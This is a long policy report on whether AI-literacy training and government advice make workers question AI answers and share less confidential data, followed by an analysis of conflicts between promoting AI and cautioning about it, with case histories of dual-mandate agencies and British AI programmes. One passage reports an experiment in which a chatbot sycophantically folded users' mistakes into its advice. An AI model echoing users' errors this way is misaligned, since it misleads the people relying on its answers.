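A ministry can require a firm to have an AI policy, but the policy only helps if staff follow it. Many workers admit in surveys to risky use, and experiments suggest that advice alone often fails to change how people use AI. Training seems to work better when people practise questioning AI answers. There is much less evidence on whether advice stops people from pasting confidential data into chatbots. No government appears to have published data on whether its own programme makes people question AI answers more or share less confidential data.

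### What workers admit to

The largest recent survey of risky AI use at work is the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*), between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). They asked workers who use AI, "At your work, how often have you…", followed by a list of behaviours.

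| Behaviour | Ever | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded company information into a public AI tool | 48% | 14% | 34% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes at work because of AI | 56% | 25% | 31% |
| Used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | 18% | 38% |

The headline shares count everyone who did not answer "never", so the 48% would include someone who uploaded one file two years ago. Even so, about a third of AI-using workers upload company information at least sometimes. The question also doesn't measure how much harm the uploads did. "Company information" includes customer records, but it could also mean sales figures that the firm has already published. But Gillespie and colleagues think the answers may understate the problem, because people dislike admitting to bad behaviour even in an anonymous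 survey. In the same survey, 57% said they had used AI without being open about it, for example by presenting its output as their own.

People may be more careful with their own data than with their employer's. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which private users rarely gave chatbots information linked to their identity or accounts. It also describes 2023 interviews with employees who generally knew that chatbots carried privacy risks but had misconceptions about them. Few of their employers had formal rules, so the employees made their own.

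A newer American survey suggests that workers now hide their AI use less. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports on a poll of 2,037 working adults for the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more honest, or they may no longer feel they need to own up to an AI-drafted email. WalkMe attributes the fall to workers "becoming more comfortable". In the same poll, 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. WalkMe has an interest in finding such problems because it sells software to fix them.

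### Trained workers check more and misuse more

Gillespie and colleagues found that rule-breaking of this kind, such as uploading company data, was more common among workers whose employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%) than among those whose employer had no policy (33%). They conclude that bans may be ineffective. They may be right, but a survey at one point in time can't show it. Some employers will have introduced rules because staff were already uploading files. Workers also can't admit to breaking a policy that doesn't exist, which lowers the figure for firms without one.

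More surprisingly, 63% of workers with some AI training reported careless or inappropriate use, against 46% of those without it. The difference remained after the team accounted for how often people used AI. But trained workers were also more likely to question AI output most or all of the time (53% against 40%). Both differences are statistically small, and training explains about 3% of the variation between workers.

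One possible reason is that training raises both skill and trust. In the team's statistical model, AI literacy was the strongest predictor of both checking AI output and using AI. Trained workers tended to trust AI more, and workers who trusted it more checked it less. People could therefore learn from a course how to check an answer, but also come to believe that they seldom need to. Trained workers may also report more of their own rule-breaking because they are better at recognising it.

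*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that people with more AI literacy check AI's output more rather than using AI less. That fits the 53% but not the 63%. Settling the question will take experiments in which researchers decide who gets the training.

### Experiments on training

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested something close to a short government lesson on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a suggested answer from ChatGPT. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

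The students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. With so few students, chance could easily explain that gap. Those who read the full text also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

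This is only weak evidence that short lessons have no effect. If the seven-point fall was real, a trial would need roughly 250 students in each group to detect it reliably. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. In one, by Chiang and Yin, the text warned people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also concerned one specific weakness, which may be easier to act on than a general account of AI's limits.

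Longer teaching with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils discussed faulty AI answers, predicted whether a prompt would work, and revised it if it didn't. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. The researchers compared 76 of them with 40 pupils who had not attended.

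| Behaviour with an incomplete prompt | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the prompt as it stood | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting it | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and they scored modestly higher on the problems. The follow-up figure is a big improvement, and the workshop had not rehearsed the science problems. However, the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less diligent, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The team also did not test whether pupils would check facts against outside sources or recognise when not to use AI. Two days is a short delay, but the Estonian students took their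 test immediately.

More training does not make people immune to bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to critically evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half were offered unaltered suggestions, and the others were offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the suggestions. The group offered flawed suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment.

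That is a serious result, because these doctors had far more training than any government course provides, and the medical knowledge to check the answers. But every doctor in the trial had this training, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only trained doctors, 60 of them.

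Training also only partly reduces the effects of sycophancy. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), people worked on a ranking task with a chatbot. When they made mistakes, the chatbot incorporated them into its advice, and both the advice and people's final answers got worse. Teaching people about AI and prompting made the chatbot less likely to repeat their wrong rankings, but their errors still carried over into its advice. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that AI literacy may not be enough and that AI companies and employers may need to change the systems too.

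### Feeling better informed

Several of these studies measured what people thought they had learned, which was a poor guide to what they did. The Estonian students who read the full text said they now knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they did not report knowing significantly more about its limits and were not significantly better at spotting its errors. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict how they behaved with the chatbot.

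*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a similar gap in questionnaire scores. Participants who learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy overall than a control group, with the clearest gains on understanding data and AI concepts. But they scored 5.53 on recognising when AI is trying to persuade them, almost the same as the control group's 5.42. The questionnaire didn't test whether they were actually harder to persuade.

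Misplaced confidence can also reduce the benefits of AI. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* describes an experiment in which people who judged their own ability accurately gained more from AI than equally able people who didn't. Those with low ability but accurate self-assessments gained the most, nearly 10 percentage points. A ministry that wants higher productivity therefore has a reason, apart from safety, to care whether a course helps people judge their ability more accurately or only makes them more confident. If Singapore surveys the confidence of its free subscribers, a rise wouldn't show which of these had happened.

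### Changing the tool or the task

Employers and software companies can also make people think before they accept an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that push users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that give them better information about how reliable the AI is.

Giving users better information has had mixed results. According to the research review in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), showing users an explanation of the AI's answer does not by itself reduce overreliance. Many real managers would therefore probably approve an AI tool's scores for job applicants, as Sarah did in the British toolkit. Having the AI admit doubt may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with words such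 as "I'm not sure, but…", though the effect depended on the phrasing.

Forced checking includes making people decide before they see the AI's answer, or delaying the answer. Sarah's employer could have her score each application before the software showed its own score. The main advantage over training is that nobody has to remember a lesson. Forced checking suits decisions with a right answer, and researchers have mostly tested it on those. An office worker who drafts letters with AI all day has no obvious point at which to make their own decision first, and would probably resent the interruption.

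Compulsory procedures can also fail for practical reasons. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment for Microsoft with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap. Some pairs wrote a plan however they liked, while others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Microsoft's Copilot draft it from the transcript. The second group produced far fewer documents, and worse ones. Of the 165 people in that group whom the team could classify, 77 never managed to meet and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed. The procedure was meant for collaboration, not safety, but a checking rule that needs two people and a working video link could fail for similar reasons.

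Workers seem to prefer help inside the software. Respondents to the WalkMe survey ranked guidance built into AI tools above separate training courses. WalkMe has a commercial interest in this finding too, but the idea is sensible because, unlike a course, a built-in message can reach people as they upload a spreadsheet.

### What firms say and what they have done

The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (Fifth Quadrant, 2024) measures whether firms act on responsible AI advice. The research company Fifth Quadrant surveyed people who make decisions about AI in 413 organisations. An average of 78% agreed with eight statements about responsible AI, while an average of 29% had put matching practices in place.

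The statements were claims about the organisation's own systems, such as "Our AI systems comply with relevant privacy and security regulations". The 78% therefore believed they were already doing well, which is more worrying than if they had only approved of ethics in general. But the size of the gap depends on which practice Fifth Quadrant matched with each statement. The match is fair for accountability, where 79% said their leaders could be held accountable for AI and 27% had clearly assigned responsibility for using it responsibly. It is poor for privacy, where the practice was reporting security weaknesses in AI systems. 31% had done this, but a firm that found no weaknesses would have had nothing to report.

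Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) measured a different gap, between organisations' confidence in their performance and their actual practices. It surveyed 418 organisations with at least 20 employees in April and May 2025. On human control of AI, 58% were highly confident, but only 23% had introduced oversight measures designed for autonomous or self-learning systems, a gap of 35 points. The size of the gap again depends on which practice is counted. It would be 21 points if measured against the 37% that had some way for a person to intervene in AI decisions.

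Other answers in the 2025 edition are more relevant to everyday use. Of the 259 organisations using generative AI, 48% had a policy on it and had told their staff about it, 47% took steps to keep confidential data out of external AI models, and 41% gave regularly updated training for particular roles. The sample left out the smallest firms, so it would not have included the six-person physiotherapy clinic.

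Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), the survey's home page, still lists the 2025 edition as current. The company has since published results from an online version that any organisation can complete. Its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that nearly 250 organisations did so, scoring 44 out of 100 on average, and that only 17% had oversight measures for autonomous systems. Organisations that volunteer for a test of responsible AI are probably keener on it than most, so the national figure may be lower.

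### What governments have measured

Australia has come closest to measuring the effect of its safety advice. The National AI Centre sponsored the 2025 Index, which Fifth Quadrant revised to follow the government's ten guardrails. By May 2025, 33% of the organisations surveyed said they had the standard in place. The highest-scoring organisations were much more likely to have adopted it than the lowest-scoring ones.

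The highest scorers also tended to be larger and to have used AI for longer, so they may have adopted the standard because they were already careful. Their scores therefore do not show that the standard improved anything. The average score across all organisations was 43 out of 100, one point lower than the year before. The list of practices had changed, so the fall means little, but there is no sign of a rise. An evaluation would need to compare firms that received the advice with similar firms that did not.

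Officials and contractors elsewhere have reported figures that are easier to collect. The company that delivers the American text-message course says the course increases AI use, and the British government counts completed courses. Both figures could rise even if people became less careful in how they use AI.

### A trial that would answer the question

The most useful trial would compare two versions of the same course. The American course would suit this because one company sends all the messages and could assign each new learner to a version at random. Half would get the current seven lessons. The other half would get a course of the same length with the "never share" rule on day 1, an exercise in removing personal details from a résumé, and practice at finding planted errors in AI answers. The second version could also tell learners which tasks AI often gets wrong, since *Measuring and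 mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends correcting specific misconceptions and giving the public simple summaries of what to expect from AI systems.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) provides a template for the tests. Its design has a short test at the start, a few days of training for a randomly chosen group, and a second test with overlapping but not identical content, so that people can't succeed by remembering answers. For safety, the second test should come about six weeks after the course and have two tasks:

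1. Learners receive eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and may look anything up. Researchers count both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject. Without the second count, a course that only made people distrust AI would look like a success.
2. Learners use a chatbot to summarise a fictional customer's letter, which includes a name, an address and a medical condition that the summary doesn't need. Researchers count how many of these details they paste in. The customer is invented, so nobody's privacy is at risk.

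Researchers would have to describe the tasks neutrally, because people who know they are taking a safety test will be careful. Puppart and Aru told their students that the study was about motivation in solving maths puzzles and explained its real purpose afterwards.

The trial would not have to be very large. Suppose 52% of learners accept a particular wrong answer after the current course, the average rate among the Estonian students. To detect a fall to 42%, researchers would need about 390 people in each group at the end. If half of the learners ignored the follow-up message, researchers would have to start with about 1,600 in total.

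Dropout is a bigger problem for these studies than small samples. If careless learners get bored and quit the safer version, those who remain will look better even if the lessons had no effect. Researchers should compare how many people finish each version and keep trying to reach those who quit. The two groups should also take the course under the same conditions. In the Gap experiment, one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so Farach and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the training from the time of day.

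A government that supplies its own AI tool could also measure real behaviour. It could read random samples of anonymised prompts, as the British Assist team did, to see whether offices that took one version of a course enter fewer names and case numbers than offices that took the other. An employer that blocks uploads of personal data, as the New South Wales authority now does, could count the blocked attempts.

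The trial should also record how often people use AI afterwards. Officials may worry that an early warning will put beginners off, and the Estonian students who rejected good answers are some reason for that worry. If the safer version reduced use, the department would have to decide how much adoption to give up for fewer leaks and errors.

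## Why might one office struggle to promote and to caution?

An official choosing between those two versions of a course would probably have a target for adoption and none for caution. An office in that position risks a mandate conflict, in which pursuing one assigned goal weakens its work on another. Economists have modelled how this happens, and several governments have experienced it with agencies that had to both promote an industry and keep it safe.

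### When an office can measure only one of its goals

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Older economic models gave each worker a single task, so they could not account for the critics' worry. When workers have several tasks, rewards also affect how they divide their attention, and they tend to give less of it to whatever nobody measures.

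In the model, a "principal", such as a ministry, wants an "agent", such as one of its offices, to do several tasks. The agent divides its effort among them and works on each until the reward for doing a little more just makes up for the extra effort. The tasks are substitutes if work on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier.

Suppose an AI office splits its effort between adoption, a, and caution, s. Its gain is w·a + v·s. Here w is how strongly ministers reward adoption, and v is what officials gain from caution, perhaps through professional pride or the wish to avoid a scandal. Its cost is ½(a² + s²) + g·a·s. The squared terms make each task harder the more of it the office does. The term with g is the interaction: a positive g means that the two tasks compete, and a negative g means that they help each other. The office does best where

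w = a + g·s and v = s + g·a,

which gives s = (v − g·w)/(1 − g²) and a = (w − g·v)/(1 − g²). Now suppose v is 1 and ministers who want faster adoption raise w from 1 to 1.6.

| Interaction | Adoption before | Adoption after | Caution before | Caution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks compete (g = 0.5) | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| No interaction (g = 0) | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The tasks help each other (g = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

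If the tasks compete, caution falls by 60%, even though v has not changed and nobody told the office to care less about caution. At w = 2, the office would drop caution completely. If the tasks help each other, the same push raises caution by 20%. People who disagree about whether one office should do both jobs therefore largely disagree about the sign of g.

Safety content could plausibly reduce adoption or increase it. A warning takes up time in a ten-minute lesson that could go to another use of AI, and it may put people off, as the Estonian experiment suggested. But trust can encourage adoption, and someone who knows where a tool fails can recommend better uses for it. The effect may also change over time. Caution could slow adoption this quarter but speed it up over a decade by preventing leaks that would scare firms away. An office with an annual target will respond to the short-run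 effect.

An office will neglect caution if caution does nothing to help it reach its adoption target, even though careful adoption may be worth far more to the public than careless adoption. The claim that safety and adoption go hand in hand may therefore be true for the country without being true for the official who has to meet the target.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strongly the principal should reward results when it can measure only one task. If ministers can measure adoption accurately, the best w is the public value of a unit of adoption minus g times the public value of a unit of caution. Say those values are 2 and 1. The best w is then 2 if the tasks don't interact, 1.5 if g is 0.5, and 2.5 if g is −0.5. A government that thinks the tasks compete should therefore reward adoption at less than its public value. In the extreme case, where the tasks draw on exactly the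 same effort and one can't be measured, it shouldn't reward results at all. Critics of test-based pay had already made much the same argument about teachers.

Besides weakening rewards, a principal can partly replace them with rules where performance is hard to measure. A ministry that cannot tell how careful a course makes people can still require every course to begin with what not to type into a chatbot. The principal can also divide the work. In the model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker ones. This is the theoretical case for splitting an office in two, but it assumes that the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that this may not be possible, since a factory worker can always work faster by taking less care.

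### From employees to agencies

Government agencies don't earn commission, so the model needs some adjustment. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) points out that Congress and the president have cruder tools, such as unpleasant hearings, budget cuts and the removal of political appointees. Biber argues that these are enough to produce the same pattern, in which agencies tend to underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. The theory can apply even to officials who sincerely share Congress's aims, and it doesn't require them to be lazy or captured by an industry.

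Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law directed it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. Timber was easy to count, and the Forest Service was slow to collect information about the other uses. It gave the other goals serious weight mostly in the later 1980s and the 1990s, partly because it had hired people from more varied backgrounds.

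He also raises an objection to this example. Some members of Congress kept asking for more timber, so the Forest Service may have been doing what its principal wanted. Similarly, if ministers care most about AI adoption, a course with few warnings may be what they want, and reorganising the office that wrote it won't change much.

Where Congress does want a better balance, Biber finds that it has several ways to get one, each with a cost.

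| Remedy | American example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Take the decision back | Since 1964 only Congress can designate wilderness areas | Uses up legislators' time |
| Split the agency | In 2002 Congress divided the immigration service into three | Linked goals still need coordination |
| Change the agency's habits | Agencies must study environmental effects before major actions | Staff may resist |
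| Let another agency comment | Agencies lobby one another over pending decisions | The first agency can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency block decisions | The wildlife service reviews actions that could harm endangered species | Lawsuits and delay |

Biber thinks splitting an agency's duties among several agencies has a limited role, although economists and political scientists suggest this remedy most often. He writes that it would be silly to put one agency in charge of logging and others in charge of mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. The agencies would have to coordinate constantly, and any body set up to coordinate them would face the original problem.

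### Four agencies that did both jobs

The clearest case of a split is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law required it to continue the American weapons programme, promote private nuclear power, and protect the public from radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety role, describes these functions in a short history as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The AEC gave priority to weapons and promotion, and the public gradually lost confidence in its safety work.

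The AEC first tried to separate promotion from regulation internally. In 1961 it removed its regulators from the general manager's authority, and two years later it moved them to a different building in another town. Criticism of its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants still grew. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the promoting and the regulating. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that on 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and that the NRC and a separate energy research agency began work on 19 January 1975. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

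The split did not remove the old attitudes at once. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found signs that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety. This is not very surprising, because the NRC had taken on many of the AEC's regulators. It is hard to know how much worse an undivided AEC would have done.

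Congress made a much smaller change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had been responsible since 1958 for both promoting civil aviation and regulating its safety. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, and critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* that the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, then asked Congress to reconsider the two roles. Congress amended the law that October.

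The amendment, section 401 of U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 264*, is titled "Elimination of dual mandate", which overstates what the text does. Congress made safety and security "the highest priorities in air commerce". It removed "promoting" from the phrase "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" but kept the other two verbs. In the duties of the FAA's administrator, it added "safety of" before "air commerce" but kept the duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The House had wanted to remove the promotional language there too, but the final text followed the Senate's version.

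The legislators who negotiated the 1996 reform said in their report, U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), that they did not intend to require any changes to the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. Because the FAA mostly kept its promotional role, the reform is poor evidence about whether removing such a role makes an agency safer. Ranking the goals could still help when they clash, but the law does not specify how much growth an official should give up for how much safety.

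The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the lease payments and regulated the drilling. AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)* describes these payments as among the government's most important non-tax income. They are a clear example of a measured goal, because the Treasury can count every dollar but nobody can count the blowouts that inspectors prevented. But the service did not do especially well on this goal either; both political parties criticised it for failing to collect all the royalties that companies owed. This failure fits weak management at least as well as the multitask model.

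In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Obama administration renamed the Minerals Management Service within months, then split it into separate offices for collecting revenue, handling leasing and enforcing safety.

The separation of leasing from safety lasted about 15 years. In July 2026 the Trump administration merged the two bureaus again. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists said the decision reversed key reforms made after the spill. Senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation a few days earlier, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026). By August the department was using what appears to be the merged agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, to propose looser rules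 for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. In its announcement, published by Oil & Gas Online as *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, the department promised both "American Energy Dominance" and strong safety oversight. Both bureaus had always answered to the same cabinet secretary, so their separation protected safety only as long as the administration in office wanted it to.

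Japan's former nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had a safety mission but belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in March 2011, a commission of Japan's parliament blamed the disaster partly on close ties between the government, its regulators and the company that ran the plant. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent body attached to the environment ministry. An office with a single official goal can therefore still be influenced by its parent department's other goals.

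### How much do competing mandates explain?

These stories have an obvious weakness as evidence. After a disaster, people look at the responsible agency, find that it had two missions and blame the combination. But Biber shows that nearly every agency has several missions, and many of these agencies have never had a disaster. The history would be more convincing if it also covered agencies that managed both jobs well.

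In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) challenges the usual explanation for the 2008 financial crisis, the Gulf spill and Fukushima, which is that each regulator failed because it also had other work to do. In the 2012 dissertation behind the book, which includes a detailed study of the Minerals Management Service, Carrigan does find that regulators with additional missions perform worse than others. But splitting them would not necessarily improve results, because two agencies may each do their own job better and still produce a worse result together if the jobs depend on each other.

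*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) compares a broad set of US federal agencies and finds that those with more programmes perform worse. This seems to be mainly because they more often have to take conflicting stances towards the same people, such as helping a company while also disciplining it. The type of goals therefore matters more than their number. The comparison can't fully settle the cause, because Congress may give more programmes to agencies whose work was already difficult. Carrigan also warns managers about the standard remedies, because ranking the goals can lead staff to neglect the lower ones, and separating them can lead to failures of coordination.

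*Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* also challenges the idea that structure is an important cause of regulatory failure. It examines the annual reports of three American bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006. All three had to keep banks sound and enforce consumer protection rules. Their attention to consumers rose and fell with politics, financial crises and each agency's own history. Annual reports are an imperfect guide to what examiners do, but the finding fits the offshore case, in which a change of administration was enough to undo the reform.

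Structure probably matters, but less than reformers assumed after each disaster. The multitask model leads to a similar conclusion. Splitting an office changes who does the work but doesn't give the half responsible for caution a way to show results. If ministers can count new users but not avoided leaks, that half may lose the next argument about the budget.

### Where the comparison with AI offices is weak

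The four agencies had power over companies: they could refuse a licence, ground an airline or shut down a reactor. Using that power cost an industry money, and the agencies or their parent ministries also wanted to help that industry. Most AI adoption offices can only advise, so the conflicting stances that Carrigan identifies hardly arise. The same friendly adviser can recommend a chatbot and tell people to remove names before using it. Offices that approve tools for subsidies are closer to the four agencies, because a vendor they reject loses sales.

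An AI office that gets the balance wrong once would also do much less harm, because a data leak from a small clinic is far less serious than a reactor meltdown. But the big accidents forced inquiries, whereas thousands of small leaks and unchecked AI answers would not, so an AI office could neglect caution for years before anyone noticed.

The measurement problem does carry over to an advisory office, because the multitask model needs only unequal rewards and doesn't depend on licensing. The effect there would be mild and would show in editorial choices, such as which lesson comes last or which line is cut when the text is too long.

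Splitting such an office could make matters worse. A separate safety office would write better warnings, but people taking the adoption course might never see them, just as firms can miss Singapore's joint advisory. Biber's model, in which one agency comments on another's work, suits this problem better. A privacy or cyber security agency could review each course before publication, and the adoption office could publish its reasons for rejecting any suggestion. Measuring caution would help more, because ministers could then reward it. In the worked example with g at 0.5, raising v from 1 to 1.3 would bring caution back to 0.67 after the push for adoption, and adoption would still be nearly twice its original level.

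## Do today's AI offices show a conflict of mandates?

Some of today's AI offices do show a conflict of mandates, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of combined offices. In a few places, the people promoting AI have dropped or ignored a warning that they could easily have used. Elsewhere, small budgets, careless editing or a change of government explain the missing warnings just as well.

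| Office | How it promotes AI | How it cautions or tests |
|---|---|---|
| UK science department, DSIT (until July 2026) | AI Skills Boost | AI Security Institute |
| Singapore's IMDA | Playbook; approved tools for grants | Governance guidance; houses the data protection regulator |
| Australia's industry department | National AI Centre | AI Safety Institute; safety advice in the Centre's own guidance |
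| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Supports AI development and uptake | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | Acts as industry's contact point in government | Tests AI models for security risks |
| US Labor Department | AI Literacy Framework; text-message course | Warnings in the same materials |

The fact that one organisation handles both AI promotion and AI safety is weak evidence of a conflict. The British institute and the American centre mainly look for dangers in the most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks. Their job does not include advising a payroll clerk on what to keep out of a chatbot. If promotion is crowding out everyday safety advice, the evidence would be in the work of the teams that write the courses and playbooks. An outsider can check for four signs of this, though each has a possible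 innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would count against that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets count users, and nobody measures careful use | Users are easier to count | Officials had a cheap way to measure careful use and passed it up |
| Safety wording shrinks or changes its name | Officials simplified it for small firms, or made mistakes | The new text is no simpler, or the edits all favour adoption |
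| A security agency gives the most specific warnings | It employs the specialists | The warning was already public and easy to copy |
| Companies that sell AI write the lessons | They know their products and charge nothing | Nobody independent checks the part about risk |

### Britain

AI Skills Boost is meant to train 10 million workers by 2030, and DSIT estimated that this could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. Officials multiplied the 10 million by the average British worker's annual output, about £77,000, and assumed that training would raise that output by 1%. They called the assumption cautious and the result highly uncertain, and promised to measure the economic returns more accurately later. The estimate leaves out losses from mistakes such as leaked customer files or invented statistics in a tender. If such mistakes cost employers only 0.2% of the trained workers'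 output, they would cancel about £1.5 billion of the gain, and counting completed courses would not reveal the loss.

Another problem is that the target is for people, but the 1,001,147 completions are of courses, and one person can take several. In May 2026 an MP asked DSIT in a written question how it tracked the number of individuals. The department replied in June that 65,965 learners had registered on the AI Skills Hub by 24 April and that the programme had delivered over a million courses, but it did not explain its method. The two figures are far apart partly because the larger one includes courses taken outside the hub.

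The government may not have properly evaluated free courses either. In April Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that the government evaluates "all government-funded AI training courses". His examples did not include AI Skills Boost, since its industry partners deliver the courses at no cost to government. For that programme he promised only that the government would continue to track delivery.

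An older scheme suggests an innocent reason for the weak measurement. Patel describes a website of free digital and numeracy courses on which the Department for Education spent more than £1 million in 2020. Officials counted web hits as registrations and some courses as complete after a user had viewed a page for three minutes. The statistics regulator raised concerns, and the department paused publication of the figures. A numeracy course has no safety goal, so British officials can evidently measure a programme badly without any conflict of mandates.

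However, the government already asks businesses about careful use of AI. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April about topics including their policies on AI use and human oversight. The department says on the research web page, *AI adoption survey 2026*, that it aimed to find out how far firms have adopted AI, what helps or hinders them, and what effects they report. One extra question, on whether anyone at the firm had taken an AI Skills Boost course, would let officials compare firms that had used the programme with firms that hadn't. The comparison would be rough, because firms that send staff on courses may be more careful anyway, but it would cost very little.

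The renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute drew more attention than any of this. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of the department dealt with. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, interpreted a new partnership with military scientists as a turn towards defence uses of AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025).

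Office workers lost almost nothing when ministers removed "safety" from the institute's name, although the change looks like a sign of conflict. The institute was not responsible for workplace advice, and its new attention to fraud is closer to everyday misuse than much of its other work. Kyle also said that growth depended on caution, because the government could not achieve the AI Opportunities Action Plan without reducing AI's risks.

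Skills England has a weaker defence for its benchmark, which leaves out the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on what not to enter into chatbots. The Centre wrote the clearest British advice on this because it employs the specialists, but anyone could have copied that advice into the benchmark in a sentence or two.

Cost and knowledge explain much of the reliance on companies. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Blair McDougall, a minister responsible for small firms, told MPs in July that a new model can quickly overturn what a business has just learned. He said the government therefore needs "to enlist the tech companies, which are living and breathing this every day", and that it had been holding meetings at 10 Downing Street with large AI suppliers to sort out what help is available to businesses.

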